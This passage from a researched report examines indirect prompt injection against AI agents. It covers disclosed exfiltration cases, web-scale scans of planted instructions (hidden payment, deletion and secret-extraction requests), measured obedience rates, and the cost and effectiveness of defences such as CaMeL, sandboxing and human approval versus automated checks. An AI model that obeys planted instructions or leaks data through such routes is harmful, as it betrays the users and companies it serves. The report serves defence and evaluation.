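According to Binance's investigation, the theft took months to prepare. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool among the steps before the theft. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) calls the AI tools "compromised" and reports that Binance has replenished 98% of the affected assets. Binance also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials,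 according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026).

The theft doesn't belong in the table because these accounts don't establish that it involved indirect prompt injection, in which an AI tool obeys instructions planted in something it reads while working. An attacker could also compromise a tool by using an engineer's credentials to type requests into it, or by altering software on the engineer's computer to change the tool itself.

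Press accounts differ in how much they emphasise the role of AI. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, focuses on employees' use of AI to write code. Constantin's headline attributes the theft to a fake job interview. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert says that the company's own AI tools became part of the hack. Whichever emphasis is right, the theft is a good reason to limit what an internal AI tool can reach, because an intruder who takes over the tool gains the same access. This applies even to a tool that never reads text from strangers.

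Other incidents also raise the question of what counts as prompt injection. In June 2026 Willison described how hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. The attackers made the request openly, and Willison thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection. The bot could change an account's owner without a proper check.

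Willison also corrected his description of the attack on Claude Code's auto mode mentioned earlier. A reader pointed out that the model had run an ordinary command in a folder where the attacker's file changed what the command did, and had never followed malicious instructions from a website. Even a perfect detector of planted instructions would miss such an attack, because it doesn't use any.

### What a case can establish

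A confirmed case proves that a shipped product had a route for attack on a particular date. This removes a fair objection from 2023, that the serious attacks had worked only in mock-ups. Confirmed cases also reveal failures that testing the model alone would not find, such as shared storage in Cline's workflow or a form on an approved Google address.

These five cases can't show how common attacks are, because nobody knows how many products researchers examined without finding anything, or how many attackers tried and failed. Three of the cases involve Microsoft, but its products may be no weaker than others that attract less attention. Microsoft says it has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, which makes Copilot an obvious target for researchers.

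The cases also provide little evidence of how much harm these attacks do. Four of the five have no known victims, and the fifth put an unwanted but legitimate program on some developers' machines. Finding a way in can also take a lot of work. Gruss said that Aim spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. A criminal might prefer to send an ordinary fake invoice, although once someone has found a way in, others can use it with much less effort.

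The companies that find these flaws often sell protection against them. Aim used its EchoLeak report to promote its guardrails, and PromptArmor ends its reports with an advertisement for its monitoring service. This commercial interest is a reason to discount their broader statements about the danger. It matters less for the flaws themselves when the vendor accepted the report and changed the product, as with EchoLeak and Superhuman.

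In the EchoLeak, Superhuman and Copilot Cowork cases, data leaked in the same way, when the user's software tried to load an image. An Embrace The Red researcher reported this problem in Bing Chat in 2023. According to the same researcher's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026), Microsoft was the first vendor to address it, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and many others followed. Three years after the Bing Chat report, the problem was still appearing in new products, including Microsoft's.

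Few victims are known, but Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom Willison quoted in December 2025, warned that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He compared this to NASA growing used to ignoring safety warnings before the Challenger disaster. Still, the shortage of known victims is some evidence that attackers are not routinely stealing email through Copilot, because some of the stolen material would probably have surfaced.

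### Uneven disclosure

Software companies have a fairly settled routine for handling security flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor usually gets about 90 days to fix it, and both then publish. The flaw often receives a number in a public catalogue called CVE and a severity score, so customers can check whether they need to act.

AI products fit this routine badly, partly because many run on the vendor's servers. The vendor can fix them without customers doing anything, so it has less reason to announce the fix. EchoLeak got a CVE number even though customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft's statement that nobody had been affected was useful to customers. But Microsoft runs the service, so outsiders largely have to take its word.

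Some fixes require customers to act. Microsoft's fix for the Outlook flaws Måløy found works only if a company turns on a setting that marks email from outside senders. Microsoft says this in its advisory, which a company might never read if it assumes its cloud software is always up to date.

Vendors and researchers also disagree about how serious a flaw is. In June 2026 the security company Varonis described an attack that could steal emails, security codes and files through Copilot's enterprise search. Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft gave it a medium score of 6.5 because the victim had to click once, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). A company that deals with the highest-scoring flaws first could put this one well down its list.

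Vendors know about some flaws before outsiders publish them. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, attributes the attack to "known-but-unresolved" flaws in the environment where Claude runs code. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that Claude's tool for reading web pages could leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. Customers can't tell from that statement how long they had been exposed.

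The clearest example of a silent repair involved a logging flaw rather than a prompt injection. In July 2025 a researcher found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a company's files without recording this in the audit log. Briefly's *Microsoft mum about M365 Copilot on-demand security bypass* quotes the researcher's complaint that Microsoft repaired the flaw and rated it "important" but decided not to tell customers. An investigator looking for signs of a planted instruction would start with that log and would have had no reason to suspect that entries were missing.

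## What has been found on the open web and in live traffic

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks in the disclosed cases. To find out what instructions other people plant, several teams have searched public web pages, and one security company has counted suspicious text in the traffic it monitors. They found thousands of planted instructions, but very few were written to steal anything, and there is almost no evidence of an agent in real use obeying one.

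### Twelve thousand hits in 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, and generally counted one as a hit only if it worked as an instruction to an AI system. This left 12,075 hits on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

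About eight pages in a million and about one host in 87,000 carried a planted instruction. The researchers call this a lower bound. A list of phrases misses unusual wordings, other languages and text inside images, and the search would also miss a site that shows its instructions only to AI agents.

A larger total, 15,387, also includes hits from two services that index internet-connected servers. The researchers searched those services for the same kinds of phrases, so the extra hits can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. They do provide more evidence of what people are trying to do, although half of the hosts in the larger set carried the same template, which may mean that they share an owner or software.

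| What the planted text tried to do | Instances |
|---|---|
| Spoil the output with random numbers or other nonsense | 8,469 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether the visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Make the system run harmful commands | 157 |
| Extract secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

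(Some texts had several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.)

Khodayari and colleagues classify the nonsense in the first row as offensive. It is aimed mainly at scrapers, the programs that copy websites automatically, and much of it is probably a protest against them. In the Common Crawl data, the sites' own operators planted 81% of the instructions. Another 18% came from people posting material such as job adverts on somebody else's platform, and under 2% came from users' comments. Greshake pointed out in 2023 that an attacker can leave instructions in a comment on somebody else's page, but few people seem to do so, at least in wording this search could detect.

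Search manipulation is a clearer attempt to gain something at the reader's expense. One site told AI systems on 540 of its pages that it was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should trust no other. Search marketers have long hidden text in web pages. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, notes that white text on a white background, a trick from the early days of search engines, has now appeared in a US court filing.

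Only 13 instances were attempts at data theft. Nine were requests for a system to reveal its own instructions, which are much less valuable to an attacker than customer records, and four were requests for secrets.

Most of this text is also old. Of the pages where the researchers found a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions then. A criminal campaign would probably change its wording and move between sites more often.

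### Google's 32% rise

Google also searched Common Crawl, using several monthly editions of two to three billion pages each. Software picked out pages with familiar injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the text by intent, and people checked the results. Google also found that most of the initial matches were harmless writing about prompt injection.

The genuine instructions included pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone, and requests from site owners to include useful context in summaries. Some businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors, in one case with text that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. Other sites tried to drive AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that streamed text endlessly.

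Google found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the files on a user's computer. It thought that most of these came from individuals experimenting or joking, and that the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It saw few signs of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

The finding that drew attention was a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it counted pages or sites. If it counted pages, one site could account for the whole increase, because a site can repeat an instruction on hundreds of pages, as the self-declared authoritative source did. Three months is also a short period, and Google doesn't report how much the figure normally varies between editions of the archive.

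Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and AI is making attacks cheaper. The forecast is reasonable, but the 32% figure is weak evidence for it. Google also sells AI products and security services, and it ends its account by promoting its defences.

### The security companies' cases

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases in March 2026 and said that attackers were actively using indirect injection. In April, Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint, another security company, described ten cases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Both companies sell protection against malicious web pages and mention their products in the reports. At least one site appears in both lists, a page with hidden instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding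 the lists together would count it twice.

Unit 42's most convincing example of criminal intent is an advert for military-style glasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts, hidden in various ways, to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system.

Other pages on the list contained instructions for an agent to buy running shoes, donate money or subscribe to a paid plan. But the list also includes a page where a blogger asked for the word "cabbage" five million times and one where a spa asked for only positive reviews.

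Across its wider data, Unit 42 classed 28.6% of cases as irrelevant output, 14.2% as data destruction and 6.2% as unauthorised transactions. Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5% of cases according to the text but 5.5% according to the chart. The larger figure is more plausible, because the shares then add up to nearly 100%. Unit 42 doesn't publish the total number of cases, so readers can't convert these percentages into counts.

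The 14.2% figure is less alarming than it looks. Unit 42 has little information about which attacks succeed, so it rates severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed. A hidden line telling an agent to delete its database is therefore rated critical, even if whoever wrote it meant it as a joke or a warning to scrapers. Google looked at similar commands and mostly saw pranks and experiments.

Sewani's list needs the same caution. One instruction asked for a secret API key, which is a password that software uses, but also told the AI not to reveal "the flag". In security competitions, a flag is the hidden text that contestants have to find, so this may have been part of an exercise. Another instruction told the AI to credit the page's author and repeat the word "cows", much like Narayanan's joke in 2023. Sewani writes that in every case an agent read the page and a real action followed,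 but he presents only the pages as evidence and doesn't identify any agent that followed their instructions.

He also suggests that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* mentions this view, but reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their hits, but saw no sign of coordination. People may be copying one another, as the Remoteli.io pranksters did in 2022.

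### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 different instructions from those they had found. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. In 81 of the 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%, the model followed the planted instruction instead. The closed commercial models did so in five of 800 runs.

Models obeyed injected instructions 3.9% of the time when the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, and 1.1% when they kept the HTML. Stripping the page removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers, so it looks like any other text. Copilot for Word had the same weakness when it discarded a document's formatting. A company that simplifies web pages before its agent reads them, perhaps to save money, may be making the agent easier to fool.

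Some of the low rates are misleading. With pages in the least processed format, models followed the planted instructions only 0.2% of the time, but about a quarter of the runs in that format ended in an error because the pages were too long for some of the models. In six runs, a model flagged the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

None of these models had tools, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would have sent the $5,000. It does suggest that the injections on the web today are mostly crude. CAISI's red team succeeded far more often with attacks tailored to one model, while most of the instructions on the web are fixed text aimed at any AI that reads the page. The low success rate therefore reflects the poor quality of the attacks as well as the strength of the models.

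### Check Point's fivefold rise in live traffic

Public web pages are only part of what a business agent reads. Common Crawl contains no private email, shared documents or support tickets, and it leaves out most social media. EchoLeak and the Superhuman attack both arrived by email, so a web scan would have missed them.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, gives figures from live traffic. Check Point, which sells AI security products, looks for malicious text in the prompts that pass through its monitoring. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed broadly stable in early 2026, but detections of long ones rose roughly fivefold from March to May, when they made up nearly 1% of what Check Point observed.

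Check Point found a rise in long malicious prompts, which it calls "consistent with" more indirect injection because long prompts are more likely to contain web pages, documents and tool output. It did not measure indirect injection directly. Its reasoning is plausible, but a user can also paste in a long jailbreak. In its own promotion, Check Point drops the "consistent with" and states in a headline in *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months.

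The 1% is also ambiguous. It is described as a share of everything observed, but the chart shows separate median detection rates for short and long prompts, which suggests that it may be a share of the long ones only. Check Point doesn't report how often its detector is wrong. If companies gave their agents more material to read that spring, the detector would have scanned more articles about prompt injection, the same harmless text that filled the first results of the web scans. A new customer or an updated detector could also change the figure. A detection shows only that the text was present, not that a model would have obeyed it.

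Check Point says these attacks have become routine. Its traffic figures are new evidence, but the rest of its evidence comes from other people's work on the same set of web pages, including the 15,387 instances and Forcepoint's ten cases.

### Signs of criminal interest

Later reports describe more attempts to make money. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler, another security vendor, had found sites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents. Google's scans ended in February, so its picture of hobbyists and pranksters may be out of date.

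Criminals have also begun to exploit certain files that coding agents trust. Check Point describes malware that planted itself in Claude Code and other AI coding tools as it spread between machines. This happened outside the laboratory, but it isn't clearly a case of prompt injection, because such files can also contain settings that run a program without going through the model.

These reports are good evidence that some criminals think agents are worth attacking. They are much weaker evidence that the attacks pay.

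### Why there are so few known losses

As of December 2026, no publicly documented case showed that indirect prompt injection had clearly caused a very large loss. One explanation is that the risk is overstated. Public warnings began more than four years ago, the technique needs no special skill, and companies have since connected agents to email, code and payments. If attacks were easy and profitable, some of the proceeds should be visible by now. The web scans fit this view, because most of what they found was nonsense, protest and advertising, and models usually ignored it.

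Rehberger sees the same record as a warning, and has compared companies' complacency to NASA's before the Challenger disaster. He borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, who studied how organisations get used to breaking their own safety rules when nothing bad happens. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the space shuttle's boosters warned before the 1986 launch that cold could damage the rubber seals. Based on data from earlier flights, they advised against launching below 53°F.

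Rehberger, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that AI vendors are treating the output of an unreliable model as though it were dependable. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so vendors reason that "it worked last time", drop human checks and let the model take more important actions. Each month without an incident makes the next such step easier to justify, even though the model has not become any safer.

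Rehberger explains how a company could become complacent, but we can't conclude from his argument that any particular company has, because a safe system would also go many months without incident. The useful evidence is what happened when something tested the system. The Challenger engineers had such evidence from flights that had landed safely. For agents, the comparable evidence comes from EchoLeak, the Superhuman leak and the other cases in which researchers' attacks succeeded.

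The web measurements show how rarely attacks test an ordinary agent. Khodayari and colleagues found attempts at data theft on at most ten of the 1.2 billion addresses. At that rate, an agent that read a million random pages would have had less than a 1% chance of meeting even one, so its clean record would be almost no evidence of how it would respond to one. The true exposure could be much higher, because real agents don't read at random and the search missed some attacks. Even so, a company can learn little from the clean record of an agent that has rarely faced a serious attempt.

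Both readings can therefore be partly right. The average risk from web pages has probably been low so far, mainly because few attackers were seriously trying. Their effort could increase much faster than a company can redesign its systems.

Willison has sided with Rehberger. In January 2026, on the technology podcast Oxide and Friends, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year (Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*). The worst version he could imagine was a worm that spreads by prompt injection, infects a programmer's computer and adds itself to the software packages the programmer publishes. He said he is one of the people who give coding agents almost unlimited access and relax a little more each time nothing goes wrong.

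He also admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months, "and every six months it doesn't happen". With about a month left, no attack had clearly fulfilled this forecast either. The Cline attack in February was similar in form to the one he predicted but did little damage, and public accounts of the far costlier Binance theft don't establish that it involved prompt injection.

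## What the safeguards cost in usefulness

Safeguards against prompt injection that don't depend on the model's judgement restrict the agent's access to data, its freedom to act alone, or its contact with the outside world. BSI remarked on the resulting loss of functionality in 2023 but had no measurements. Researchers have since measured losses ranging from almost none to most of the agent's work.

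### Cutting off outbound data

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode makes it harder for planted text to send a ChatGPT user's data to an attacker. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents it as an option for a small group of security-conscious users and says most people don't need it. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that in February only Enterprise and similar plans had it. On 5 June OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that companies set up themselves. Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good to me" because the mode removes one part of the lethal trifecta.

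Lockdown Mode's restrictions are part of ChatGPT's software, so they apply even when the model follows a planted instruction. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date or missing. It can't fetch images from the web, the route by which data leaked in the EchoLeak, Superhuman and Copilot Cowork cases. It can't download files to analyse, although users can still upload them. The setting also switches off deep research and agent mode, so a company that wanted ChatGPT as an agent would lose most of what it was paying for.

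Lockdown Mode still lets the model read planted text, so an instruction in an uploaded file or a stored web page can make an answer wrong, much as the infected Word documents made Copilot falsify figures. The setting also does not affect network access in Codex.

Connected apps are another gap in Lockdown Mode, which doesn't automatically disable them in company-managed workspaces. Administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything unless the administrator is sure that an attacker can't see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but it can supply the sensitive data that an attacker wants. So an administrator has to know who can see what in every connected service, and a mistake could let that data leak.

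### Separating planning from reading

A company can instead let the agent act but keep strangers' text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison's dual-LLM pattern, proposed in 2023, uses two models to do this. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model with no tools. An ordinary software controller runs the tools and passes content around under labels.

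If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as variable 1. The privileged model sends a command to summarize variable 1, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as variable 2. The privileged model then sends the controller a command to display variable 2, without having read the email or the summary. An instruction planted in the email could spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant send or delete anything.

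The drawback is that the privileged model has to direct work it can't see. Willison also expected these assistants to be much more complicated to build. A single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in the pattern. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes can replace it with the attacker's. The assistant then carries out the right plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

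The researchers' own design, CaMeL, deals with this by tracking data as well as separating the models. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags, called capabilities, against the company's policies. If a policy allows email only to trusted recipients, an address extracted from the notes fails the check, and the system blocks the message or asks the user.

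Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. But someone has to write and maintain its policies, which made him "deeply nervous". After two decades in application security, he still hadn't fully figured out the access rules in Amazon's cloud service.

CaMeL also stops agents from completing many ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured it with GPT-5.1 on tasks that require running commands on a computer. The table also includes results from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of business decisions.

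| Test | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without protection | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 63.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Kashyap and colleagues | 98.4% | 77.0% | 97.3% | 45.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 95.3% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 1.3% |

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, found a smaller loss of about 20%. No attacks succeeded in their tests of CaMeL, but it used roughly five times as many tokens. Companies usually pay for models by the token, so CaMeL can also make each task several times more expensive. Three of these four teams were promoting rival defences, so they had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. But Zhang and colleagues, who were presenting a benchmark, found the largest loss.

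The differences probably depend on how much an agent has to find out before it can choose its next step. A planner can easily write a program to fetch a file and send it to a known person. It will struggle when the right action depends on the contents of a complaint, as it often does in business.

CaMeL's poor security result in the command-line test is harder to explain. Of the 126 attacks, 57 succeeded. CaMeL trusts the user's own request by design, but only 15 of the attacks were placed there, so most of the failures must have another cause. The result is a reason for companies to test CaMeL in the setting where they plan to use it, because its guarantees depend on the policies and tools around it.

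Wen and colleagues' own design, AgentSys, gives up the guarantee so that the agent stays flexible. A temporary worker agent reads each tool's output and returns only the fields that the main agent asked for in advance, such as a name and an email address. The main agent can then use those values to plan its next step. AgentSys completed 64.4% of tasks, slightly more than the unprotected agent, but used about four times as many tokens. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time.

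A text field can still contain an instruction. When an automated attacker kept refining its attempts against AgentSys, the success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. Both rates are much lower than with no protection, but a successful attack would do a company the most harm in banking.

Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for whatever might appear. Their protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five attempts. A company would get the second result only if it had some way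 to recognise which attempt had worked.

Planted text couldn't add steps to these plans, but it could influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advert as a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dealing with cookie banners. They had left out CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to write for mouse clicks because the same click can close a window or delete a file.

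### Isolating the agent

Developers can also run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files it can open and the services it can contact. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that controls where private data can go. The agent refers to a data item by name, such as "passport number", and GAAP tracks the item's value through the agent's program. The first time the agent tries to send the item to each recipient, GAAP prompts the user for permission and saves the answer. It also records what each outside service has received, so it can detect the passport number if an airline's confirmation later repeats it.

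GAAP blocked every data-disclosure attack in the tests and lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 10%. This is a small loss for a firm guarantee against disclosure, but GAAP isn't designed to stop an agent from carrying out the wrong action, such as paying too much.

Kashyap and colleagues' system, Argus, works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It infers from the user's request which files and network addresses the agent may use, and holds any other risky operation until a check approves it. If the check rejects the operation, Argus stops only the program responsible, and the agent can try another approach. Argus took 21.2 milliseconds to attach to an agent and lowered the task completion rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

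Argus reduces the agent's usefulness so little partly because it lets more attacks through. It lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28.6 percentage points across four models, but 38.9% of attacks still worked against GPT-5.1. It also raised false alarms in 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2, although the agent usually recovered and finished the task. When its fixed rules can't settle a case, Argus relies on another LLM's judgement.

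A safeguard with low overhead can still make an agent much less useful. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that IsolateGPT, an earlier design that keeps an agent's apps apart, added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its developers tested. But when Wen and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, it completed only 6.25% of the tasks.

### Asking a person to approve

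Human approval leaves the agent with all its abilities and relies on a person to stop anything dangerous. It appears to add only a little time, but users are prone to approval fatigue, the careless clicking that Willison predicted in 2023. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

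In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

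The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the check had allowed. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's performance didn't change with the length of the session.

The testers may have been less careful than employees would be, because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is very large, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful.

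Human review may still be useful in some cases. In the study, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about quality, not safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to a stream of commands. A clerk who reviews 20 payments a day may therefore do much better than a developer who clicks through 50 technical requests in an afternoon.

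Anthropic used these results to justify changing Claude Code's default. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans ran in auto mode unless the user or administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers at first, to give administrators time to review the change. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the same three plans.

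Willison objected the next day that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He agreed that it was better than constantly asking people for approval, but he worried more about planted instructions than accidental damage. He suggested an attack he thought no version of auto mode could stop, in which a malicious software package could contain instructions for the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup step that steals data. Developers run similar steps all the time, so an automated check would have little basis for blocking this one.

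For a prompt injection to succeed, the attacker has to get the model to propose a dangerous command and the check has to miss it, so the 11% miss rate isn't the attack's success rate. If the model proposed such a command 1% of the time and the check missed 11% of them at random, about one attempt in 900 would succeed. But a skilled attacker wouldn't choose commands at random. In a separate test, the security organisation Apollo Research inserted attacks designed to find the check's weaknesses, and after Anthropic's improvements the check still missed 7% of them.

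### What the payment workflow could keep doing

Each safeguard would leave the manufacturer with a different version of the invoice workflow described earlier.

| Safeguard | What the agent could still do | What the manufacturer would give up | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outbound data | Read invoices, look up suppliers and draft payments | Automatic replies | A draft with the wrong payee or amount |
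| A plan written before reading, with rules for payee and amount | Pay invoices that match an existing order, using the account on file | Automatic handling of new accounts and unexpected charges | Payment of the wrong genuine order |
| A restricted environment | The whole job, using only the mailbox and accounting system | Time spent setting up and maintaining the restrictions | A false payment through the accounting system |
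| A clerk's approval for each payment | Everything except releasing the money | Some of the saving in staff time | A tired clerk approves a false payment |
| An automated check on each action | The whole job, including releasing the money | Very little | The check misses a plausible false payment |

A sandbox gives this workflow little protection, because the agent needs access to the accounting system and an attacker can do harm through that access. The sandbox would still stop an agent following a planted instruction from reaching unrelated company files.

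The second safeguard protects money best, but it also shows how hard the rules are to write. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL with a program that checks the whole plan before the agent runs any of it. One rule forbids an agent from sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the program identifies the step responsible and the model can try to write a better plan, which avoids starting work that the system would later block.

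Under this rule, the agent can't take the amount from the invoice, because the supplier wrote it. The agent would have to use the manufacturer's own purchase order, which works for 200 boxes at an agreed price but not for a repair billed by the hour. A clerk would have to handle the repair bill.

Even the boxes could cause trouble, because CaMeLoT normally treats any value derived from untrusted data as untrusted, and the agent may have used a number on the invoice to find the purchase order. The manufacturer would then have to add an exception for values from its own database. Planted text could then still make the agent pay the wrong order, but the money would go to a genuine supplier's account. The manufacturer could probably recover it, so the risk is much smaller than with a transfer to a criminal.

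### Automatic checks or fixed limits

Many people who use agents for ordinary work have good reason to think that trained resistance and automatic checks now protect them well enough. No attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode in the 720-attempt evaluation, and developers can undo most coding mistakes. Anthropic reports that users on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. These users chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway, but long tasks do go faster when the agent doesn't keep stopping for permission.

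Anthropic also had a model re-grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The result is still consistent with the controlled study, and it weakens the idea that keeping a person involved is enough to make a company safer.

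AttriGuard is evidence that better checks needn't make agents much less useful. Before each tool call, it runs the agent again with the outside text altered so that the agent is less likely to follow instructions in it. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, AttriGuard treats the text as the cause and blocks the call. It stopped every attack in the fixed tests, but reduced usefulness by about 3% and doubled the number of tokens used.

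AttriGuard isn't provably secure, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Attackers who knew how it worked and could make many attempts succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences in that test. AttriGuard also doesn't try to protect users who let untrusted text fully determine an action, for example by telling an agent to complete every item on a list that an outsider can edit. An agent that pays invoices exactly as written is in nearly the same position.

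Others trust only limits that hold whatever the model does. In June 2025, a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft proposed several designs with such limits, which openly trade usefulness for security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Willison (2025) praised the paper in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* quotes its conclusion that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees". Models have become much more resistant since then, but a low failure rate in tests is not a guarantee. After reading Anthropic's results, Willison decided to work harder on finding a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

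Fixed limits can be trusted only to prevent the specific thing they block. Lockdown Mode doesn't keep answers accurate, and GAAP doesn't protect payments. In the EchoLeak and Superhuman cases, the lists of approved sites were also fixed limits, but researchers got data out through sites on those lists.

The better choice depends mainly on whether the company can undo a mistake. Automatic checks seem good enough for drafting a report or changing code that someone will review before release. They aren't enough on their own for large bank transfers, and even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The manufacturer could let the agent read and draft freely, allow automatic payments only when the account is already on file and the amount matches an order, and send everything else to a clerk. It could estimate the work saved by counting how many of last year's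 invoices would have met those conditions.

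## Surveys, expert statements and official advice on adoption

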